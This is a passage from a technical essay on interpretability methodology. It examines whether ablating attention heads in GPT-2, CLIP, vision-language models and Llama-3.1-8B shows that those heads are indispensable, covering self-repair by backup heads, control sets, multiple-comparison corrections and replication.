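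The test is partly circular, because researchers originally found the eight backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five heads on this list were known backups, and the method's AUC was 0.983. The original test still gave an AUC of 0.909 when restricted to the last three layers, where all eight backups are, so the method isn't just picking late heads.

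The result depends heavily on which heads the experimenter removes first. With the matched wrong sets from the previous section, the AUC was about 0.40. Starting with only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. An experimenter who is unsure about a head should probably leave it out of the known set.

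The joint removals also show where the interaction lies. These are losses from an original margin of 2.57 logits:

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the joint loss is close to the sum of the single losses. But removing both groups together lowers the margin by 0.72 more than the two groups' separate losses combined, which is why the total loss is 1.9 times the sum of the single losses. The ceiling on accuracy that complicates Xu's example can't explain this interaction, because the measure here is a logit margin.

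Even so, about half of the margin remains when all eleven heads are removed, so the eight backups don't account for all of the compensation. After the name movers are removed, the eight backups add about 1.1 logits of direct contribution, and the other 133 heads together add about 1.2. That 1.2 includes the effect of the suppressing heads suppressing less.

### Induction heads

An *induction head* continues a repeated sequence. When the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that came after it last time and copies that token. If a story has introduced someone called Okonkwo and the text reaches "Okon" again, an induction head raises the logit of "kwo". The head finds the right position using information about which token came before each one, which an earlier *previous-token head* can supply.

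In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (August 2026) measured what happens when a model loses its induction heads. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the name-mover study.) Each test prompt has 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, so the model can predict only the second block, by copying the first. The *induction gain* is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, and in GPT-2 small it is 12.40 nats. Wang replaces heads with their mean output and reports how much of this gain disappears.

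The five most typical induction heads were those that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier occurrence. Wang also looked for a larger group around them, using only the model's weights. For each pair of heads, a coupling score measures how well what the earlier head writes lines up with what the later head reads:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

*W* is the matrix the earlier head writes through, *R* is the matrix the later head reads through, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Wang linked pairs of heads with unusually high scores, divided the network into groups with a standard clustering algorithm, and removed the group where the induction heads were concentrated. The last two columns of the table show the median for five random sets of the same size, either with the same number of heads in each layer as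 the removed group or drawn only from outside it.

| Model | Group size | Five heads | Group without the five | Whole group | Control matched by layer | Control from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
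| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium is the clearest case. Removing the five heads destroys less than 5 per cent of the gain, while removing the whole group destroys 93 per cent and removing random sets of that size destroys only 2 per cent. GPT-2 large shows a similar pattern, but its group contains a quarter of all the heads, and removing random sets that large destroys 20 to 24 per cent of the gain. A figure above 100 per cent means that the model predicts the copied block worse than the original one. Removing the group also raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the damage is general and we can learn little about induction from it.

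The controls have problems in two other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so the layer-matched control had to include 222 heads from the group itself. In GPT-Neo, removing even random heads from outside the group eliminated 63.5 per cent of the gain. Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

The effect in GPT-2 medium looks larger in nats than as a percentage of the gain. Removing the five heads raises the loss on the copied block from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from about 82 to 54 per cent. The percentage of the gain is only 4.7 because the full gain is more than 12 nats. The difference between the models is still very large, since removing five heads in GPT-2 small raises the same loss from 0.21 to 7.65 nats.

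Wang interprets the results as compensation by redundant heads. But in GPT-2 medium, removing the other 42 heads while leaving the five in place eliminates 75 per cent of the gain. If those 42 were only backups for the five, removing them should have had little effect. They may do much of the copying in the intact model, or supply information that the five need. Recording the outputs of the 42 heads before and after removing the five would help to distinguish between these explanations.

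GPT-2 small gives better evidence of an interaction. Removing one previous-token head from its group destroys 1.9 per cent of the gain, and removing 24 others alone destroys 13.5 per cent, but removing all 25 together destroys 72.9 per cent. One explanation is that some of the 24 can replace the previous-token head. If we instead split the group into the five induction heads and the other 25, the separate losses add up to 134 per cent, well above the joint loss of 95 per cent. This interaction is negative, as it would be if the 25 provide input to the five, but the ceiling near 100 per cent would also make it negative. Wang's general statement that removing the whole group does far more damage than removing its parts therefore depends on how the group is divided.

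These results complicate an earlier remark by Rushing and Nanda, who listed heads that continue a repeated sequence among those the network doesn't seem to compensate for. The remark fits GPT-2 small, which loses most of this ability when five such heads are removed. It fits GPT-2 medium less well, although Wang measured the model's overall performance and did not show any other head responding. The remark and the GPT-2 medium result can both be right if there is redundancy without self-repair, meaning that several heads already do the same work and none of them changes when another is removed.

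Xu reports that a circuit of three to six induction heads is necessary in every model tested. Xu's test is harder, because each prompt contains only one repeated pair of random tokens among 256. Even when intact, the three largest models answered correctly only 1 to 5 per cent of the time. Removing a few heads may destroy an ability that barely works, even if a stronger ability could survive the same loss. In a 124-million-parameter model, removing six selected heads lowered accuracy from 16.1 to 0.85 per cent, and removing a matched random set lowered it to 10.6 per cent. Accuracy therefore fell 2.8 times as much with the selected heads removed as with the random ones removed, not about four times as Xu states.

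Gong and colleagues also used induction to test their method on eight other models, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. They took the four strongest induction heads as the known set and removed them along with the ten other heads that the method ranked highest. In every model, this did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads. Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model also beat random choice in all eight models, and did more damage than conditional co-ablation in three of them. A gradient-based ranking did slightly more damage on average than conditional co-ablation. The test shows that the method finds heads that matter for induction, but not that those heads were silent before the removal.

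### The objection that removing many heads breaks any model

Removing several heads together may have a large effect because of how many were removed, rather than which ones. To check this, experimenters can remove comparison sets with the same number of heads in each layer, since some layers matter more than others. It is best to measure both the total damage from each comparison set and the interaction, which is the difference between that damage and the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. General disruption could also make the total larger than the sum. Gong and colleagues measured the interaction for random sets of eleven heads, the same size as their chosen set, and found that the losses were roughly additive.

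Removing a matched control set can leave performance on a task intact and still affect the model. In Xu's main test, removing the four control heads hardly changed accuracy, but on a harder version with longer gaps and distracting words, removing them raised accuracy from 0.221 to 0.340.

Measuring something unrelated to the task helps separate specific from general damage. In Xu's model, removing the four chosen heads or the four control heads raised the loss on ordinary text by similar amounts, 0.117 and 0.096, but only removing the chosen heads destroyed codeword retrieval. Removing all 16 heads harmed retrieval hardly more than removing the chosen four, while the loss on ordinary text more than doubled. Wang's first block of random tokens is a weaker check, because even an intact model can't predict it well. In GPT-2 small, removing the group barely changed the loss on that block but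 raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which makes perplexity about two-thirds higher.

Another way to answer the objection is to turn the name movers down gradually instead of removing them, as Gong and colleagues did. With the name movers at half strength, the known backups' outputs were 8 per cent larger than normal, and with the name movers gone, 15 per cent larger. The outputs of random heads changed by less than 1 per cent. Such steady growth from a small disturbance is hard to attribute to the network breaking down.

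Instead of removing the suspected backups too, we can freeze them at their intact outputs, as in the previous section. Any further loss then comes from preventing their response to the original removal. On the Mary task, the further loss was 0.57 logits when the eight known backups were frozen and 0.90 when the method's top eight were frozen. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, but with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a single random set would have been a poor control.

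Freezing measures how much of the repair depends on a head's response, but a head can respond without taking over. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score lowered the margin by 1.36 logits, although none of them was a known backup. Freezing a suppressing head such as 10.7, for instance, would keep it pushing "Mary" down at full strength, so the margin would fall even though the head never copies her name. The gradient-based score also doesn't predict the result for individual heads very well. Across twelve tests (four kinds of known heads, each with three prompt templates), the rank correlation between the score and the repair measured by freezing was positive eleven times but averaged only 0.12.

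Recording each candidate head's direct effect before and after the removal helps to tell whether the head is taking over or just suppressing less. Head 10.6, a known backup, contributes 0.07 logits to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 once the name movers are removed. A suppressing head's contribution starts negative and moves towards zero.

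## Judging a claim that particular heads are indispensable

When an ablation does a lot of damage, researchers often call the removed heads "critical" or "causally necessary". But a drop in performance can also come from chance, from a search through many heads, or from general disruption that has little to do with the task. Calling a head indispensable is a stronger claim than calling it necessary, because it means that removing the head eliminates most of the performance on the task.

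### What one positive result is worth

Bayes' rule works for positive results as it does for nulls. With the same three quantities as before (the prior π, the power of the test, and the false-positive rate α), the probability that a detected effect is real is

$$P(\text{effect}\mid\text{hit})=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{power}}{\pi\cdot\text{power}+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 heads have an effect of the stated size, and the test has a power of 0.5, so it detects 50 of them. At the 5 per cent level, it also falsely flags 45 of the other 900, so just over half of the 95 flagged heads have a real effect. The table also covers large effects, which fewer heads have but the test rarely misses. The priors are again illustrative.

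| Effect | Prior | Power | Level (α) | Real hits per 1,000 heads | False hits | Probability that a hit is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Moderate | 10% | 0.5 | 1% | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Large | 1% | 0.9 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Large | 1% | 0.9 | 0.01% | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |

A result significant at the 1 per cent level is fairly convincing evidence of a moderate effect, but a large effect reported at that level is only about as likely to be real as not, because so few heads have large effects to begin with. Still, a positive result is usually more informative than a null one. In the second row, a positive result multiplies the odds of an effect by power/α, which is 50, while a null result only halves them.

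The 99 per cent in the last row assumes that false alarms arise only by chance, which is the only kind α covers. Suppose that for 1 in 100 of the heads that don't matter, the intervention causes a large drop, perhaps because zeroing the head removes a constant that later layers rely on. The probability that a hit is real then falls to 47 per cent. More prompts would make the p-value smaller without changing that figure, because the drop would appear on the new prompts too. The misplaced cut that Huang found in existing code is a flaw of this kind, since it gives the wrong heads repeatable effects.

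### Searching a thousand heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. If none of them mattered and an experimenter tested each one at the 5 per cent level, about 51 would still appear to have an effect. If a paper then described only the most striking of these, readers could not tell that anything was wrong.

The top head's measured effect also tends to be too large. If ablating a head flips 5 per cent of answers on a 1,000-item test, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.7 points. Among 1,024 heads with no true effect on accuracy and independent errors, the largest apparent drop would typically be about 3.2 standard errors, or 2.3 points. Real effects are overstated in the same way, because the top-ranked head usually has both a large true effect and a chance error that adds to it.

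The simplest remedy for the false alarms is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,024 heads, each head's effect must reach p < 0.00005, or about 4.1 standard errors instead of 2. *Holm's method* is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the significance level divided by 1,024, the second smallest with the level divided by 1,023, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

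A correction for multiple comparisons limits false alarms but leaves the selected heads' effects overstated. To fix that, the experimenter has to measure those heads again on prompts that weren't used to choose them. The control heads have to be measured on the same new prompts, because on the original ones the selected heads have an advantage over random heads simply because they were chosen for their results there.

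The number of tests should account for every choice the experimenter made after seeing results. Someone who tries three prompt templates, two measures and two replacements, then reports the combination with the largest drop, has run twelve sweeps. Fresh data also protects against this selection, provided the experimenter fixes all the choices before using it.

### What to compare the chosen heads with

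A corrected p-value may show that removing the heads does harm, but it doesn't show that removing other heads would do less. Testing that requires removing a control set of other heads, and the test is much easier to pass with some control sets than with others.

The weakest control consists of the heads that came last in the ranking under test. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used it in a study of how models that take images and text find objects. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 models for the coordinates of a box around a named object. To rank the heads, they took 50 photographs and made a second version of each with the object painted out. For each head, they copied its output from the run on the original photograph into the run on the altered one, and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

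$$\text{MF}=\frac{P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{src}}}$$

P is the model's perplexity on the correct answer. The subscripts stand for the altered photograph, the altered photograph with one head's output copied in, and the original. A score of 1 means the head restores everything, and 0 means it restores nothing.

They then zeroed a growing share of the heads in order of score. Accuracy at drawing boxes fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of heads with scores near zero. They conclude from this comparison that the high-scoring heads are causally necessary.

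The conclusion may be right, but almost any ranking would pass this test, even one based only on how much each head writes. The lowest-ranked heads would be idle, so removing them would do nothing, while removing many of the highest-ranked heads would probably damage any task, including drawing boxes. The control heads also come largely from different layers than the top-ranked heads. In the LLaVA models, most of the scores that aren't near zero are in layers 11 to 16, and in InternVL, the dominant heads are in layers 16 to 22.

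Two further results are also compatible with general damage to the model. Removing the heads that scored highest for naming objects sharply lowered accuracy at drawing boxes too, although the two tasks share few of their top heads. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model first identifies an object and then locates it. That is plausible, but general damage would also lower accuracy on both tasks. Testing the model without those heads on a task unrelated to images would help distinguish the two explanations.

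The same paper uses a better control in its experiments on image tokens. In the smaller LLaVA model, replacing the 8 per cent of image tokens that cover the object with an average token lowered accuracy from 35.3 to 5.9 per cent, while replacing an equal number of random tokens lowered it only to 35.1 per cent. The head experiments could just as easily have used randomly chosen heads as a control.

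*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on spatial relations such as "left of" and "behind", repeats the comparison with heads that scored near zero. It also tests removing heads with negative scores, meaning heads whose copied output had made the answer worse. If the scores reflected what heads do in the intact model, removing these heads should have improved performance. Instead, performance declined gradually, by an amount that depended on the model. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the negative scores to a clash between the copied output and the altered image, rather than to a harmful role in normal use. Removing a head can therefore hurt performance even when its score is negative, which a control made only of heads near zero could not show.

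Better controls remove more of the differences between the chosen heads and the rest:

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What could still explain a larger drop |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked heads | The ranking is pure noise | The chosen heads are merely more active, or in more sensitive layers |
| Random heads, same number | Removing any heads in that number does the same damage | Layer, activity |
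| Random heads, same number in each layer | The layer matters and the particular heads don't | The chosen heads write larger vectors |
| Heads matched for layer and size of disturbance | Any change of that size at that depth does the same damage | The chosen heads serve many tasks |

For the last of these, the experimenter needs a measure of disturbance that doesn't refer to the task. One option is the average length of the difference between what the heads normally write and what replaces it. For heads in the same layer, the experimenter has to add the outputs before measuring the length, since two large vectors can partly cancel. The experimenter can then draw several thousand sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, and keep those whose disturbance is within, say, 10 per cent of the chosen set's. Matching on damage to task performance would defeat the purpose,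 because that is the quantity in dispute.

Even with this control, finding out whether a head serves one task or all of them requires testing the ablation on a second task.

The number of control sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If removing the chosen set does more damage than removing any of *r* random sets, the p-value is 1/(*r* + 1), the lowest possible. That is 0.001 for 999 sets, 0.048 for 20 and 0.5 for a single set.

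### Twenty random sets, and one

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show how much this number matters in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. (This is not the Liu who led the study of spatial relations.) CLIP is a family of models that match images with descriptions. Written words can mislead these models, so they may label a picture of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" is written across it. The researchers looked for the heads that carry the written word into CLIP's summary of the image. They then blocked the flow of information from the image patches in those heads and measured how much accuracy at naming the object recovered.

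The experiment therefore tests whether the heads are necessary for a mistake. If they are, suppressing them should improve the model's answers on images with misleading text and barely change its answers on clean images.

For each of five CLIP image encoders, they also suppressed 20 random sets of heads, of the same size and from the same pool of late layers. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on images with misleading text:

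| Encoder | Chosen heads | Random sets, mean ± standard deviation | Worst random set | Best random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 ± 12.4 | −35.9 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 ± 12.7 | −45.3 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 ± 7.0 | −14.1 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 ± 9.5 | −19.5 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 ± 17.0 | −45.6 | +12.6 |

The chosen heads beat every random set on every encoder. On the largest encoder, Liu and colleagues note that the margin over the best random set is only 0.2 points. For that encoder they rely more on the average and on the accuracy lost on clean images, which was 3.3 points for the chosen heads and an average of 8.9 for the random sets.

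With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value for a single encoder was about 0.048. Agreement across all five encoders is much stronger evidence than a result from one, although they aren't fully independent because they share a design and training data. Differences between layers could also explain part of the result, because the random sets came from the same range of layers but didn't match the number of heads in each layer.

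On the largest encoder, results for the random sets ranged from a loss of 46 points to a gain of 13, so a researcher who drew only one set would have reached a different view of the chosen heads depending on the draw.

The paper also corrects for multiple testing, using Holm's method. Of its 20 comparisons (five encoders on four sets of images with misleading text), 19 remain significant, and the exception used only 110 images. But these comparisons are all with the unmodified model. On ViT-H/14, suppressing random late heads also raised accuracy, by 7.9 points on average, so showing that the right heads were chosen also requires a comparison with random sets of heads.

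When the researchers extended the method to larger models that answer questions about images, they drew one random set, with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen one. These are the results for Gemma-3 12B, as the percentage of 3,166 questions that it answered correctly:

| Questions | Intact | Chosen heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
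| Misleading text, easy | 50.7 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| Misleading text, medium | 48.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Misleading text, hard | 46.7 | 46.9 | 46.0 |

On the easy and medium questions, zeroing random heads did as well as zeroing the chosen ones. On the hard questions, zeroing the chosen heads produced 28 more correct answers than zeroing random heads. Most of that gap comes from the random heads, since zeroing them lost 20 answers relative to the intact model, while zeroing the chosen heads gained 8. Liu and colleagues give a p-value of 0.03 for this difference, which would not be significant after correcting for three sets of questions. They do not claim that their selection beats random selection in these models, and the data would not support that claim.

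Their evidence is therefore good for CLIP encoders and weak for the larger models, even though the method is the same and the explanation of what the heads do is similar. A reader who saw only the gains over the intact model would have had no reason to distinguish the two cases.

### Five heads for grade-school maths

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports the most convincing positive result for a language model. Zeroing five chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5 to 37.8 per cent, a drop of about 41 percentage points, or 52 per cent of the original score. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by 6 points. On general multiple-choice tests, zeroing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by only 1 point.

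The researchers found the five heads without testing any head alone. They made 100 random *masks*, each of which switches off about 2 per cent of the heads, or roughly 20 of them, and measured accuracy on 100 questions under each mask. Then they worked out which heads best account for the bad scores. Let *y* be the list of 100 accuracies, and let Φ be a table with a 1 wherever a mask switches a head off. They choose the head effects *x* by a method called Lasso:

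$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\;\frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

M is the number of masks, and β₀ is the accuracy with every head on. The first term rewards a good fit. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the effects, which favors solutions where most heads have no effect. With 1,024 unknown effects and 100 measurements, the problem has a usable answer only if few heads matter. The method selects the five heads with the most negative effects. Removing heads one at a time would have taken 1,024 evaluations instead of 100.

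The method assumes that the effects of heads add up, and treats interactions as noise. Two heads that back each other up would both score close to zero, because only about 1 mask in 2,500 turns off any given pair together. So the method is suited to finding heads whose removal hurts the model even when nearly all the others are present. It can't estimate how common such heads are.

The result stands up to two obvious objections. The final scores come from the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, apparently including the 100 used for the search. Even if the model had lost every correct answer on those 100, its accuracy on the rest would still have fallen by more than 37 points. The drop was also nearly as large when the heads' outputs were replaced with their averages instead of zeros, so a missing constant isn't the main cause.

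The five heads might also matter for writing long answers rather than for maths, since GSM8K requires long answers and the general tests don't. Pruning the sink heads that Sok and colleagues studied produced a similar contrast, with no sign that those heads specialised in maths. But removing the five heads did even more damage on a separate set of arithmetic questions, which don't need long answers. Removing heads selected on that set lowered the GSM8K score by 37 points.

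The search with random masks also found two heads that earlier work had identified. The paper notes that Nikankin and colleagues (2024) used other methods to study arithmetic in the same model and singled out heads 15.13 and 16.21, one of which attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing just these two lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points.

The evidence for the other three heads is much thinner. This is what happened in one run as the researchers removed more of the heads they had selected:

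| Heads removed | Accuracy on GSM8K | Further drop from the last head added | Total drop on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | – | – |
| 1 | 50.4 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 44.7 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 38.9 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 30.1 | 8.8 | 1.1 |

The first head alone accounts for more than half of the 48-point drop. The researchers say that fewer than five heads usually matter for a task and that the extra ones allow for errors in the search. When they compared their five with the top five from testing heads one at a time, only a third of the heads were the same on average. Evidence that the set is indispensable therefore doesn't show that each head in it is. To show that, an experimenter would remove each head alone, and also restore each one while the other four are missing.

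"Indispensable" is a little strong even for the set, since without it the model still solves nearly half as many problems as before. The word fits some single heads in the same model better. Zeroing head 1.29, in the second layer, lowers the GSM8K score by 77 points, to almost nothing, and the model tends to repeat one sentence when given maths questions. It also reduces the score on a programming test from 58 to zero and the general average by 38 points. The paper calls head 1.29 a *universal head*. A researcher who had measured only GSM8K would have found it before either of the arithmetic heads, and might well have described it as the model's centre for mathematics.

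The researchers filtered universal heads out of their lists. That makes sense when looking for specialised heads, but it means the small effect on general tests is partly a product of the selection. The result shows that some heads have a large effect on maths and little effect elsewhere, but not that heads with a large effect on maths are usually like that. The researchers checked the effect of using averages in place of zeros only for the maths heads, so some of the damage from removing universal heads could come from losing the constant part of their output.

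The random control could also be stronger. The paper doesn't give the number of random sets, and the five heads come mostly from layers 12 to 16, while the random heads appear to come from the whole model. With a gap this large, a control matched by layer would be unlikely to overturn the result, but it would take little compute.

### Who has to explain the result

Most heads have little effect when removed alone, so a claim that a particular head is indispensable is initially unlikely to be true. Anyone making the claim should state the task and the size of the effect, check that the ablation is applied in the right place, and confirm the effect on fresh prompts, using a threshold that accounts for having searched many heads. They should also compare the effect with that of removing many control sets of heads matched by layer, and with the head's effect on a different task that the model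 can do. These checks need only one model and a modest amount of computing.

In the third row of the first table, a hit at the 1 per cent level gave a 48 per cent probability that the effect was large. A second hit on new prompts, with the same power and level, raises that to 99 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors in the two runs are independent, so the most useful repeat changes whatever is most likely to have gone wrong. If a false effect comes from zeroing a constant in the head's output, a second run with zeros will reproduce it, and only replacing the output with something other than zeros can expose it.

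Papers use the word "seed" for several kinds of repetition, which rule out different errors. In the maths study, new seeds rerun the search on the same model. In the CLIP study, the researchers score heads with an auxiliary network, and retraining it twice for the smallest encoder gave almost identical head rankings (rank correlations of at least 0.989). This shows that the selection is repeatable but not that the selected heads matter, although the two can go together. In InternVL-3.5, for example, the selections from two runs agreed poorly in the deepest layers, and suppressing the heads had no effect on accuracy.

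Neither kind of seed involves retraining the main model. In a retrained model, "head 16.21" would have no special meaning, because nothing fixes which head in a layer learns which function. A claim about head 16.21 therefore applies only to one set of weights. Researchers can use other models to test a general claim, such as that language models depend on a handful of heads for arithmetic.

The maths study tested six models. Removing five heads lowered GSM8K scores by between 23 and 61 points in all of them, with an average loss of at most 1.3 points on the general tests. Results on the separate arithmetic questions varied more between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the heads selected on GSM8K cut the arithmetic score from 68 to 15 per cent. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, removing them cut GSM8K from 33 to 10 per cent, but arithmetic only fell from 52 to 50 per cent, so "maths heads"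 is not a good name for those five. The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the model. Removing five of them ruins copying in GPT-2 small but hardly affects it in GPT-2 medium.

Once there is strong evidence that particular heads are indispensable, a sceptic can't dismiss it just by saying that heads are generally redundant. The prior already includes that fact, so using it again would count it twice. The sceptic must instead offer another explanation for the results, preferably a testable one. The evidence is strong enough for heads 15.13 and 16.21 in Llama-3.1-8B. The effect is far too large for chance, it persists when the replacement or the dataset changes, and independent work had already linked both heads to arithmetic. The burden of proof is still on the researchers for the other three heads in the set. The same is true for the heads that Schaumlöffel and colleagues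 call necessary for drawing boxes, at least until someone compares them with random heads from the same layers.

### Whether a high bar protects the assumption of redundancy

A reasonable objection to these demands is that they would make the belief in redundancy sustain itself, whether or not it was true. If a head has to pass a very strict test before anyone accepts that it matters, few heads will pass. People will then conclude that few heads matter, which lowers the prior for the next head and makes the test seem too lenient.

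An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level detects an effect of 2.8 standard errors 80 per cent of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads, it detects the same effect only about 10 per cent of the time. If 20 heads had effects of that size, a corrected sweep would find about two of them, and a later paper might cite the result as evidence that only two heads matter.

Splitting the search into two stages avoids most of the loss. The first stage tests every head at the 5 per cent level and treats the hits only as candidates. With 20 real effects among 1,024 heads, this would produce about 66 candidates, 16 of them real. The second stage tests those 66 on four times as many prompts, all of them fresh, and corrects for 66 tests. Quadrupling the prompts halves the standard error, so nearly all of the 16 would pass, and the chance of any false alarm would be at most 5 per cent. The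 second stage adds about a quarter to the compute used by the first.

The strict threshold is for claiming that a particular head is indispensable, and a head that fails it may still be necessary. For estimating how many heads matter, the raw count at an ordinary threshold, corrected for missed effects and false alarms as in the discussion of null results, is a better guide than the number that pass the strict test.

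The objection is weaker against claims that a head is indispensable, because the effects are large. Removing the first maths head lowers the score by 28 points on a test of more than a thousand questions, a drop that would pass any correction in common use. When the same researchers looked for heads involved in swearing, all four of their search methods ranked the same head of Llama-3.1-8B first. Removing that head cut the number of swear words by 82 per cent and lowered scores on the general tests by 0.2 points. The exact figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 prompts, half of which had also been used to choose the heads, but an effect that large is easy to detect.

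Such heads are exceptions to the usual pattern, as the last encoder-decoder layer was in Michel's translation model. They make it risky to assume that heads are redundant, because an engineer who deleted heads from Llama-3.1-8B at random would eventually delete head 1.29.
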